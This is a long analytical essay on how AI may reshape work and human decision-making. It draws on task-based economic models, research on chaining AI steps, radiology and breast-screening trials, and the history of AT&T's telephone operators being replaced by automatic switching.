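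The future of the labor share depends heavily on new tasks. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarizes a 2026 working paper by Autor and three colleagues, who found that new kinds of work pay a premium because they require scarce expertise. Plants built during the Second World War seem to have moved local workers into better-paid, more skilled work. It is uncertain whether AI will do the same. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, Acemoglu asks where people's new tasks will come from and answers, "I don't think we know those yet." The standard model assumes that people start out better than machines at new tasks. That was reasonable for looms and spreadsheets, but an AI system that learns quickly might take over a new task almost as soon as it appears.

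### Acemoglu's 0.66 percent

In 2024 Acemoglu used the task framework to estimate how much AI would add to US productivity over ten years. The measure was total factor productivity, meaning the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. The final version, Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), relies on a result called Hulten's theorem. If AI works by making tasks cheaper, the gain for the whole economy is roughly the share of tasks it affects, weighted by their value, times the average cost saving on them:

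0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66 percent

Acemoglu got the 4.6 percent by multiplying two earlier estimates. Researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania had scored which tasks language models could speed up, and by those scores about 20 percent of tasks by value were exposed. A separate study of computer vision found that firms could profitably automate only about 23 percent of the exposed work.

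Acemoglu estimated the cost saving by averaging the results of early studies of writing and customer support, which gave a saving of about 27 percent on labor. Labor makes up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so the saving on total cost was 14.4 percent. In the April 2024 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu had estimated the productivity gain at 0.71 percent. Acemoglu thought even these figures might be too high, because the early studies covered tasks that were easy to learn and had clear measures of success.

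The 23 percent is the weakest input. It comes from vision systems that a firm often had to adapt to each use at considerable expense, whereas one language model can do many kinds of work with little preparation. Recalculating with larger inputs shows how much the answer depends on them:

| Share of tasks affected | Average cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 14.4% | 0.66% |
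| 20% (every exposed task) | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 14.4% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 30% | 15% |

US productivity has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1947. By Acemoglu's estimate, AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to that, while by the estimate in the bottom row it would add about 1.4. The larger results are rougher because Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes. Still, the original estimate is now mainly of historical interest because its inputs describe the AI of about 2023, and today's systems can do many more tasks.

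The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's framework but covers more occupations, and estimates a gain of about 1.5 percent by 2035. It counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. This turns the count of tasks back into a count of jobs, and the result depends on the cutoff, as Frey and Osborne's did.

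*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones, above all faster research. It suggests that even a moderate shift toward AI-heavy research could double the rate of productivity growth. The objection is good, and it has become stronger as AI has taken on more research work. Acemoglu's result holds only if AI's effects come from savings on individual tasks. Researchers' pay is a small part of the economy, so cheaper research would barely change his estimate, even if the discoveries transformed other industries.

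### What the multiplication leaves out

Multiplying the share of tasks automated by the cost saving gives the same productivity gain whether those tasks are scattered across every job or make up whole jobs. Suppose an insurer has 100 equally paid claims handlers, who each spend two hours of a 40-hour week deciding which claims to pay. Software could take over those two hours from everyone, or it could take over all the work of five handlers. Either way it does 5 percent of the work, so the productivity gain is the same if the cost saving is.

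Job statistics would probably show the loss of the five handlers, but they might show nothing if everyone lost two hours and filled the time with other work. That second change would move far more decisions, because none of the 100 handlers would decide claims any more, whereas 95 still would after the loss of five jobs.

The order of the work matters too. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that the share of steps exposed to AI can mislead when the steps depend on one another.

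Weighting tasks by cost can also hide a loss of human decision-making, as can measuring AI's share of GDP. Suppose a loan takes an officer four hours, including an hour and a half to collect the papers and two minutes for the final approval. Collecting the papers is then about 38 percent of the labor cost and the approval less than 1 percent. If software takes over the approval, a productivity estimate correctly shows almost no gain, though the officer no longer decides any loans.

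Weighting tasks by cost doesn't always understate decisions. A judge may spend weeks hearing a case before ruling, and the time and salary involved would give that work a substantial weight. The problem is worst where one person decides quickly after others have done long preparation, which is common in banks, insurers and benefit offices. A monitor could instead weight each step by how much depends on it, such as the amount of money lent. Estimating productivity doesn't require such weights, and Acemoglu's paper wasn't meant to show who decides.

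### Losing the easy tasks or the hard ones

Bookkeepers and stock clerks both did a great deal of routine work that computers could take over, so a simple count of exposed tasks would predict a similar future for both. What happened to them was very different. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, give these figures for the United States, with hourly pay adjusted for inflation:

| | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
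|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks remained. Computers took over much of the bookkeepers' simpler work, such as recording transactions, and left them with problems that required training, so fewer people could do the job, and those who could earned more. For stock clerks, computers took over the harder parts, such as calculating prices and compiling inventories. What remained was mostly counting, weighing and shelving, which almost anyone could do, so more people entered the job and pay fell.

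They define expertise as the ability to do a particular task, and it matters for pay when few people have it. Their 2024 lecture, *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*, compares a school crossing guard with an air traffic controller. Both prevent collisions, but median earnings are $36,370 a year for guards and $137,380 for controllers.

The formal model ranks tasks by difficulty *t* and workers by expertise *e*. A worker can do a task only if *e* is at least as large as *t*. An occupation combines tasks of different difficulty, and anyone who holds the job must be able to do every task that machines don't. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter. This differs from the Acemoglu–Restrepo model, in which a firm can assign each task separately to whoever does it most cheaply.

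To test the idea, Autor and Thompson measured the expertise in thousands of task descriptions by looking at the words. Specialists tend to use words that are rare in general writing and appear mostly in one field. "Luminance", for example, is about a thousand times rarer than "color". The method underrates a physicist who "devises procedures for physical testing of materials", because the words are ordinary, and it initially rated "mop" as fairly expert. Autor and Thompson partly corrected for these errors with a list of words that fourth graders know. The resulting scores help predict which occupations pay more, even after allowing for education.

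Autor and Thompson then compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018. The two sets rarely use the same wording for the same task, so they used software to convert each description into a point in a mathematical space where similar meanings lie close together. They counted 1977 tasks with no close match in 2018 as removed, and 2018 tasks with no close match in 1977 as new. They then linked these changes to pay and employment in 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018.

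In occupations that lost their simpler tasks, pay tended to rise and employment to fall, relative to other occupations. The reverse tended to happen in occupations that lost expert tasks. The number of tasks had a separate effect on employment, which grew in occupations that gained tasks and shrank in those that lost them. Someone who counted only lost tasks would therefore expect employment to fall in both kinds of occupation, and could easily get the direction wrong for jobs like the stock clerk's.

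Other explanations are possible for any one occupation. Firms may have needed fewer bookkeepers once each could do more, as Autor and Thompson acknowledge. Growth in retail and warehousing probably created jobs for stock clerks too, though rising demand alone should have raised their pay. The evidence across occupations is stronger. Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977, and the result predicted what later happened to its pay and employment. Later changes in the occupation can't have produced that result, because the calculation uses only the tasks from 1977.

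*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) applies the argument to AI, and it fits the loan officer well. If software collects the papers, the officer spends more time judging applications, and the bank may employ fewer officers at higher pay. If software judges the applications, the officer only greets applicants and explains the forms. More people can do that work, so pay falls and the number of officers may grow. A count of roles would then rise even though software had taken over the officers' decisions.

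Falling pay alongside rising employment could therefore serve as a warning sign, though an imperfect one, because expertise differs from authority. A highly trained analyst may only give advice, while a manager with ordinary skills can refuse a loan.

Rising pay doesn't prove that an occupation is safe from automation either. In Autor and Thompson's model, automation moves from easier tasks to harder ones, and pay in an occupation rises as machines take over its easier parts. Once machines can do its hardest task, anyone can do what is left. Pay then suddenly drops to the level of unskilled work and employment jumps, even though the technology has improved smoothly. The data compare only the beginning and end of a period of almost forty years, so they can't show whether real occupations change this abruptly.

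## Why steady AI improvement can reorganize work in jumps

In Autor and Thompson's model, the sudden change comes at the end, once machines can do the hardest task in an occupation. Several papers from 2026 predict jumps much earlier, while AI is improving smoothly and people still do part of the work. These papers all drop the standard task model's assumption that a firm can automate one task without affecting how it does the others.

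### One check for several steps

Demirer and colleagues explain their theory with the example of a data scientist whose work has five steps: choosing a business question, finding the data, building the analysis, drafting a report and presenting the findings. Most economists would call each step a task. In the model, steps can be manual, augmented or automated. A person does manual steps without AI, and AI can automate a step only if the output goes straight to another AI step.

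Suppose the data scientist asks an AI system for a draft report, and the system also finds the data and runs the analysis for it. The data scientist reads only the report. Finding the data and running the analysis are automated, drafting is augmented, and the three steps form what the paper calls a chain. The data scientist now only has to choose the question, check the report and present it.

In the model, a check takes the same time however long the chain is, so a longer chain spreads one check over more work. But AI has to get every step right, so longer chains fail more often.

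Chaining steps together can lead a firm to give AI a step that people do better. In one of the paper's examples, AI succeeds at the middle step of three only 30 percent of the time. A person needs 6 units of time for that step, while checking AI's repeated attempts at it would take almost 12. If each step went to whichever of them could finish it in less time, the three would take 35.4 units. Having AI do all three as a chain takes 15.6, including the failed attempts. Someone scoring tasks one at a time would probably rate the middle step as safe from automation.

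The order of the steps matters too. In another example, AI is fairly good at two of four steps. The firm chains those two if they are adjacent, but uses no AI if they alternate with the hard ones. The exposure score is 50 percent in both cases.

### How checks disappear

The thresholds are easiest to see in a job with four equal steps. A person needs 10 minutes for each step, and a check takes 4 minutes. AI succeeds at each step with probability *q*, and a check always reveals whether the chain worked. If it failed, AI runs the whole chain again and the person checks again. A chain of *n* steps needs 1/*q*^*n* attempts on average, so it costs the person

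4 / *q*^*n* minutes

Doing everything by hand takes 40 minutes. Checking every step takes 16/*q* minutes, two chains of two steps take 8/*q*², and one chain of four takes 4/*q*⁴. These are the average minutes of human time for each plan:

| AI's chance of success per step | All manual | Four checks | Two checks | One check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | **40** | 45.7 | 65.3 | 266.6 |
| 0.45 | 40 | **35.6** | 39.5 | 97.5 |
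| 0.60 | 40 | 26.7 | **22.2** | 30.9 |
| 0.80 | 40 | 20.0 | 12.5 | **9.8** |

As AI improves steadily, the cheapest plan jumps from manual work to four human checks at *q* = 0.40, to two at 0.50, and to one at about 0.71. Demirer and colleagues call such switching points reorganization thresholds. No other combination, such as a chain of three and a single step, is ever cheaper than the best of these four plans.

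The person's working time doesn't jump when the work is reorganized. At *q* = 0.50, four checks and two checks both take 32 minutes on average, and at 0.71 two checks and one check both take 16. The average number of times the person checks something also stays the same across each of these switches, because longer chains fail more often and need more rechecking. At *q* = 0.40, the person goes from doing all four steps to doing none of them, but works 40 minutes either way. Data on hours worked would therefore show a smooth decline and no sign of a reorganization.

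The loan officer's papers, score, approval and signature are four steps of this kind. With four checks, the officer sees the score before the software approves anything. With two, the officer sees the score and later the signed contract, but not the papers behind the score or the approval as a separate step. With one, the officer sees only the finished contract and could still refuse to send it, but would have to work out from the contract that something had gone wrong three steps earlier.

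This is also the most doubtful part of the model, because a report based on the wrong data can still read well. Demirer and colleagues allow that longer chains might take longer to check, and say the mechanism still works as long as the extra checking takes less time than checking the added step on its own. In the four-step job, one extra minute of checking for each added step would move the last two switches to 0.625 and about 0.84. If the checker had to spend the full 4 minutes on every step in the chain, chaining would never save time, and all four checks would stay. The result therefore depends heavily on how much the final output reveals about mistakes in earlier steps. A programmer can run the finished code and see whether it works, but a bank may not know for years whether it scored an applicant correctly.

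Keeping the checks gets relatively more expensive as AI improves. At *q* = 0.90, a single check takes about 6 minutes of human time and four checks take nearly 18. A bank that kept all four would pay for almost three times as much staff time as a competitor that kept one. The theory therefore makes the competitive pressure in the gradual disempowerment argument concrete, at least where a bank doesn't expect the extra checks to prevent costly mistakes.

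The thresholds may also explain why better AI sometimes seems to achieve little. Below *q* = 0.40, improvement saves this firm nothing. At each of the two later switches, the time saved by a small further improvement doubles.

### What the data show about chains

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions with two datasets. One was O\*NET, which doesn't put an occupation's tasks in order, so they had a language model order them. The other was a catalog of business processes, such as procurement and order management, with 13,482 steps in 525 groups. Practitioners had listed the steps in the order they perform them. To find out which tasks AI actually does, the researchers used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude. They gave each step in the catalog the label of the O\*NET task with the most similar wording.

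Steps done by AI appeared next to each other more often than they would by chance. The average run of consecutive AI steps was 1.45 steps long in O\*NET and 1.16 in the business processes, both longer than when the researchers shuffled the steps. But neighboring steps tend to be similar, so AI may simply be good at both.

The next test partly addresses that objection by comparing similar tasks in different occupations. With controls for occupation group or type of work, a task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done by AI if the task just before or after it was. Tasks two places away made no detectable difference. This is probably the best evidence for chaining, but it comes only from O\*NET because the business catalog had too few comparable steps to repeat the test.

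The third prediction was that AI does less of the work when the steps it could do are scattered. The researchers found no effect distinguishable from zero in O\*NET. But in the business processes, when scatter was one standard deviation higher, the share of steps done by AI was 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower for the same level of exposure.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the null result to the order of the O\*NET tasks, which a language model guessed. That is plausible, because this test depends on the order of the whole workflow, whereas the other two depend mostly on neighboring tasks. Still, the guessed order was good enough to support the first two predictions, and it is awkward to trust it only when the results agree with the theory. The business catalog has a different weakness, because matching by wording left only 4 percent of its steps marked as done by AI.

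These tests measure AI use at one point in time and count a step as done by AI whether or not a person checked it, so they don't show whether work reorganized in a jump. To detect a reorganization threshold, researchers would have to follow the same workflow for several years and record who checked which steps.

### When qualities multiply

Firms might also reorganize suddenly because poor work on one task spoils the rest. Economists call this an O-ring problem, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) assumes that task qualities multiply together, so good work on one task is worth more when the others are also done well.

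A small example shows why a firm might then automate two tasks together. Suppose a product has two parts and is worth $100 times the quality of one part times the quality of the other. A person makes each part at a quality of 0.8, so the product is worth $64. A machine makes either part at 0.95 and costs $13 more than the person. One machine raises the value to $76, a gain of $12, which is less than the extra $13. Two machines raise it to $90.25, a gain of $26.25, which is slightly more than the extra $26, so the firm buys both. If machine quality had risen gradually from 0.80, the firm would have gone straight from no machines to two when quality reached about 0.949.

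Gans and Goldfarb add that a worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Because the qualities of the tasks multiply, doing one task better raises the value of the others, and the worker may earn more. They conclude that when tasks depend on each other in this way, the usual exposure indices, which add up the risk task by task, overstate how many people AI will displace.

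The conclusion holds only if customers will pay for better work. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. Lawyers who no longer review documents could spend more time on strategy, but there might instead be less legal work and fewer lawyers. Gans thinks the outcome depends on the remaining tasks, demand and how firms redraw the job. He also warns that two occupations with the same average exposure to AI can have very different futures if one has its exposure concentrated in a few tasks.

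Firms that buy AI systems in bundles could also take decisions away from people all at once. An insurer might find that software for reading claims pays for itself only when bought together with software for deciding them.

### Tasks that people learn from

Doing one task can make a person better at another. Trammell (2026) argues in *Workflows and Automation* that this is one reason employers hire people for jobs instead of paying them by the task. The same effect can also delay the benefits of automation.

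Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) quotes an example of a programmer who spends four hours a day writing code and four debugging it. AI can now write the code, but people find bugs more easily in code they wrote themselves. If the programmer debugs AI's code half as fast, debugging takes eight hours and the AI has saved no time. If AI then learns to debug too, the time saved jumps from zero to eight hours.

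Until then, it can make sense for people to keep doing tasks that AI could do, because the practice makes them better at the rest. The number of tasks AI can do would rise for years while the number people use it for hardly changed. Then a modest improvement in debugging could shift both tasks to AI at once. AT&T's telephone operators also had tasks that depended on one another, so the pattern may not be limited to software. Trammell's result gives more reason to track capability before use rises, though it does little to predict when the jump will come.

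### Weak and strong bundles

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) studies how AI's effect on a job depends on the cost of taking a task out of it. In the model, a job has two tasks, and AI can either help a person with one or do it alone and leave the person with the other. If separating the tasks is cheap, the bundle is weak and the job narrows. If it is expensive, the bundle is strong, and AI makes the person more productive without removing anyone from the work.

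In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano gives three reasons why the tasks in a job might form a strong bundle, meaning one that is hard to split. Customers' needs may be hard to predict. A Chinese customer service firm had used its own AI model for two years and still needed human agents, because a routine call could turn delicate and switching between AI and people cost too much. Doing one task may also teach the worker something useful for others, as in Trammell's theory. And when several contributions go into one result, it may be hard to tell who made a mistake, so clients and regulators want a person to be responsible.

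A travel agent's job is a bundle of tasks, and booking flights was easy to separate from the others. Employment of travel agents is now more than 60 percent below its peak in the dot-com years. The agents who stayed moved toward planning expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025.

Strong bundles protect employment more than human decision-making. A client who wants a person to hold responsible needs a human signature, but a loan officer can provide one by clicking "approve" on everything, without exercising judgment.

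A strong bundle can also become weak. According to Markus' Academy's summary of his July 2026 talk, *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano sees unbundling as the real threat to workers. If coordination gets easier, AI takes over more of the tasks and only "shells of jobs" remain. The Chinese firm might reach that point once its AI can hand over difficult calls smoothly, even if the AI gets no better at answering questions.

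Not every theory of this kind predicts jumps. Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026) predicts that smooth progress usually changes the content of jobs smoothly. Work reorganizes suddenly when the number of separate jobs changes, or when a machine has a standard interface that lets the firm cleanly separate the machine's task from the others. A senior job can also survive while the junior role that used to do the automated task disappears.

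Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, go further and argue that AI takes over occupations action by action, and that fear of liability slows the process. Their evidence for gradual change is weak. They had four fairly small language models from 2024 score 2,087 work activities, and scores from one point in time can't show how fast change happens. Their formula could even produce jumps. It rules out automating any activity where a failure could injure someone, and sharply limits automation where a failure could lead to a lawsuit. If a new law or insurance policy made some of those activities less risky for firms, AI could take over many of them at once, even if it hadn't improved.

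### Radiology ten years after Hinton

Radiology is a popular test of these theories because Hinton's 2016 forecast was so definite. AI has since spread through medical imaging, but demand for radiologists has grown too. Chicago Booth Review reports that some US hospitals and imaging centers have had backlogs of over a month. In his July 2026 talk, Garicano described radiology as one of the best-paid medical specialties, with record hiring.

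Garicano considers radiology a strong bundle. A radiologist who has talked to the patient and read the clinical record interprets the scan better, and surgeons want to discuss difficult cases with somebody. O-ring automation could also explain the continued demand for radiologists, since time saved on routine scans can go to harder ones. A simpler explanation is that aging populations need more scans, which would keep radiologists busy even if reading scans were easy to separate from the rest of the job. The continued demand refutes the forecast that radiologists would soon be unnecessary, but we can't tell from it which theory is right.

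Forecasts for radiology differ widely. In *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026), Beger, Korchi and Agten each wrote a job description for 2035. Korchi expects more radiologists, while Beger expects fewer, with better jobs. Agten expects the profession to split into a small elite, a group doing hands-on procedures, and many poorly paid radiologists who audit AI reports remotely. In Agten's version, a count of radiologists might fall only a little even though AI had taken over most routine reading. The three acknowledge that nobody has deployed autonomous reporting on that scale. Beger works for GE HealthCare, which makes imaging equipment, and the other two are radiologists.

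### What AI decides in breast screening

AI has gone furthest toward making reading decisions in breast cancer screening, where the reader mostly judges whether a woman should come back for more tests. The reader usually works from a list of images without meeting her. In Garicano's terms, this job is a much weaker bundle of tasks than the rest of radiology.

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which scans needed both. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in the trial's first report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023). The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each level. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read scans scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the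 software also marked suspicious areas on the riskier scans.

Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists did 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the control group. This is a 44 percent reduction, from about 2.1 readings per woman to 1.2. They found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the control group, with the same rate of false alarms.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final results, which cover almost 106,000 women. The main worry was that single reading would miss cancers that showed up before the next screening. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so the AI procedure met the trial's standard for being no worse. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without.

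A radiologist still read every scan and could call any woman back. The AI score determined whether a second radiologist would read the scan too. It also influenced recall decisions. Radiologists were instructed to call back women whose scans were in the riskiest 1 percent unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, so the score set the default for those scans.

Counting radiologists would not have revealed this change, and neither would listing their tasks, since reading mammograms would still be on the list. Counting the readings per scan reveals it immediately. As in the four-step job, the number of checks in MASAI fell while a person remained at the end. MASAI also shows how suddenly a hospital can reorganize, because the second reading disappeared for roughly nine in ten scans as soon as they entered the AI group. But researchers imposed that change for an experiment, so it doesn't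 show that hospitals would make it on their own at some threshold.

Other programs divide the decision differently. In a UK trial that Beger and colleagues cite, AI replaced the second reader, which cut human reading by 46 percent with equivalent results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which AI read each scan in addition to two radiologists. A high enough AI score sent the scan to a meeting of radiologists even if neither reader had flagged it, but AI couldn't close a case. Germany's program still requires two independent radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

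A software update can change which women's scans get a second radiologist without anyone at the hospital changing the rules. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version that MASAI used with a newer one, on Norwegian screening data. The older version gave its top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5 percent. Under MASAI's rules, more of those women would have had two radiologists look at their scans. This update seems to have been an improvement, but an update that made the score worse could also take effect without a rule change.

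People noticed the transfer of decisions in MASAI at once because they had designed it. The trial had a control group and a safety analysis partway through, and it used cancer registries to find cancers the readers had missed. A hospital that adopts the same procedure for routine use has no control group. Beger and colleagues report that most radiology departments also lack the staff and systems to keep evaluating AI after installing it.

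Going back to two readers could be difficult too. In the MASAI trial, only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read scans alone. Radiologists get that experience largely by reading ordinary scans, and a hospital that has halved the reading has fewer scans for its trainees to read.

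## Telephone operators and the automatic switchboard

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, was the largest employer in the United States, and about half its workers were operators who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next six decades, the company automated that task. In one paper, the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross study why AT&T took so long, and in another they study what happened to the women.

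### More than plugging in wires

When someone picked up a telephone, a light came on at the exchange and an "A" operator asked for the number. She usually passed the call to a "B" operator, who rang the other line. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) reports that at busy times an A operator might connect 200 to 300 calls an hour and a B operator 800 to 1,000. The A operator also timed each call and wrote the billing ticket. Other operators looked up numbers, set up long-distance calls and dealt with wrong numbers and faulty lines.

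Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic switch in 1889, allegedly because the local operator, who was married to a competitor, was redirecting his calls. Some small independent telephone companies adopted his system, but AT&T's trials in the early 1900s found no real savings and no better service. Its engineers first recommended automatic switching in 1917, for large cities, and expected it to reduce the need for operators by 70 to 80 percent. AT&T's first dial telephones entered service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919.

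The delay was partly due to poor early machines and partly due to the rest of the business, which depended on operators. Callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, and they couldn't dial the name until AT&T matched letters to the numbers on the dial. AT&T also had to replace telephones and directories, find new ways to monitor calls and handle emergencies, hire maintenance staff, get regulators to approve new prices, and teach its customers to dial.

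Feigenbaum and Gross express the problem in a model. Each of the firm's activities, such as billing, involves a task of its own plus the shared task of switching calls. Automating either task saves α/2, and using the same technology for both saves a further β because they fit together. Apart from the price of the equipment, one activity then costs

- 1 − β if both tasks are manual,
- 1 − α/2 if only the switching is automatic,
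- 1 − α − β if both are automatic.

With α at 0.2 and β at 0.15, the cost is 0.85 by hand, 0.90 with automatic switching alone and 0.65 with everything automatic. So even if a machine switches calls more cheaply than an operator, it can raise the company's costs unless the company changes the other tasks too. Like the newer theories of interdependent tasks, the model predicts a jump from automating nothing to automating everything. AT&T's records show that it made a long list of such changes, but not how much of the delay came from these changes and how much from the quality of the machines.

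After 1919 the main obstacle to automatic switching was the size of the market. A city with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections, so manual switching became very expensive in large cities but stayed manageable in small towns. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 7 percent of those outside the largest 500. The last exchange to convert, in June 1978, was on Santa Catalina Island in California, home to about 2,000 people. AT&T's position as a regulated monopoly might also have slowed the change, but the change took 64 years in Britain and 79 in Australia, where the state ran the telephones.

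In any one place the change was sudden. A telephone company spent two or three years preparing an exchange and set a date, usually a Saturday at midnight, when people made few calls. Technicians then took a few minutes to cut the wires to the manual switchboard and connect them to the automatic one. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939.

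### The women who lost the work

Differences in timing like this one made it possible to measure the effect on jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, dated the changeovers from an AT&T list and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They used complete census records from 1910 to 1940 to compare cities that had switched with cities that hadn't. Their main sample was about 2,850 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 switched by 1940. Larger cities switched earlier, so the comparison accounts for city size. Before the changeovers, young women's employment followed similar trends in both groups.

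Individual operators were harder to follow because most women changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 operators to the next census using family trees from the genealogy website FamilySearch, where descendants had already linked many women's records. They compared these operators with other working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighborhoods.

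Operators whose city switched to automatic switchboards were 8 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to still be telephone company operators at the next census. The effect was limited because turnover was already as high as 40 percent a year. Women over 25, who were more likely to have made a career of the job, suffered most and were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among operators of all ages who kept working, the switch raised the chance of ending up in a lower-paying occupation by about 10 points.

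Young women who entered the labor market later did better. The number working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as a city switched, but the share of young women with a job didn't measurably change. More of them became typists and secretaries, or took lower-paid work in restaurants. This is encouraging but uncertain, because the lost operator jobs had employed only about 0.7 percent of all young women in these cities, and the margin of error for young women's overall employment is slightly larger than that. Their employment did fall after changeovers in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest.

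### A national count that kept rising

The collapse in each city is surprisingly hard to find in the national figures. These are the census counts that Feigenbaum and Gross give, with the last row calculated from their percentages:

| | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators in the telephone industry | 73,000 | 135,000 | 182,000 | 153,000 |
| Operators in other industries | 2,400 | 5,700 | 22,800 | 41,200 |
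| Young, white, US-born women among telephone industry operators | 52,000 | 92,000 | 108,000 | 42,000 |

By 1930, AT&T had moved 32 percent of its telephones to dial, yet the telephone industry had 35 percent more operators than in 1920 because the network was growing so fast. In the 1930s the dial share rose to 60 percent and the industry's operators fell by 16 percent. But hotels, hospitals and large firms were hiring operators for their own switchboards, so the total number of operators fell by only 5 percent. Someone tracking the national count of operators would have seen ten years of growth followed by a mild decline, which the Depression could easily have explained.

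Counting operators by city would have shown the change at once, and counting them by age would have shown it by 1940. The number of young women operating switchboards for telephone companies fell by about 60 percent in the 1930s. The machines took over local calls, which beginners had handled, and left long-distance calls and inquiries to more experienced operators. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern among bookkeepers.

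### Who noticed, and what they did

AT&T's engineers had forecast the loss of most local operators two years before the first changeover. The public learned of it later from local newspapers, which reported nearly every changeover, often in advance. Readers needed to know when to start dialing, but many articles were about the operators who would lose their jobs.

The Women's Bureau of the federal Department of Labor did not publish a report on displaced operators until 1933, fourteen years after Norfolk. The report described them as a "large enough group to be of public interest" and followed 78 women in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again, 33 had found work in other industries, and 27 had done neither. According to the report, telephone companies had asked local businesses to help the women find work.

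In 1940 Congress held hearings at which AT&T executives faced representatives of the operators' union. One witness, Rose Sullivan, warned that telephone service would be completely mechanized "in a few years", but it took another 38 years.

The operators were in a weak position to resist. In the early 1920s, just as AT&T began to automate, company unions replaced their independent ones. Earlier organizing doesn't seem to have protected them either. Cities where operators had unionized by 1920 were, if anything, somewhat more likely to automate by 1940, even after accounting for city size.

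State regulators had the best opportunity to examine the change, because telephone companies needed their approval to raise local rates. Companies often asked for an increase when they introduced dial service, citing the cost of the equipment. But the regulators' job was to judge whether the price was fair, and the loss of operators was more a public concern than a matter they had to rule on.

The loss of operators' jobs led to public scrutiny. Feigenbaum and Gross trace the government reports and hearings to steady newspaper coverage of the job losses, but they describe no case in which scrutiny stopped a changeover. The main slowdowns came from the Depression and a wartime copper shortage. Returning to manual switching would have been feasible for a long time, since thousands of exchanges still employed people who knew how to run a switchboard, but AT&T had little reason to do it and nobody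 else had the power.

### One occupation in sixty years

Automation almost never eliminates entire occupations. According to Charter's *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away*, the economist James Bessen checked which of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census (some reports say 270) still existed in 2010. He found that only the elevator operator's disappearance could be "largely attributed to automation".

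Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* reports that 32 other occupations disappeared because demand fell and five because technology made them obsolete. The World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017) gives boardinghouse keepers as an example of the first group and telegraph operators as an example of the second. Whether an occupation became obsolete or was automated is a matter of judgment, but counting all five obsolete occupations as automated would bring the total to only six in sixty years.

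Telephone operators don't appear in Bessen's count of eliminated occupations, because some people still held the job in 2010. The count therefore misses one of the largest episodes of automation in history. It is good evidence that machines seldom take over everything in a job, which was Bessen's point. It would be nearly useless as a warning, because in sixty years it would have registered only the loss of elevator operators, and only after the last of them had gone. Even that job disappeared slowly. Fox News dates the automatic elevator to 1900 and says Americans needed about five decades to get comfortable with it.

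Bessen's best-known example of a role that survived automation is the bank teller. Cash machines took over much of the work of counting out money, so each branch needed fewer tellers. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the remaining tellers spent more time helping customers and selling the bank's services. Counting tellers would not have revealed this task erosion.

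Cash machines also took over a small decision. A teller used to check the account and decide whether a customer could withdraw money, and the machine now applies the bank's limit automatically. Most customers probably lost little, because the teller was following the bank's rules too.

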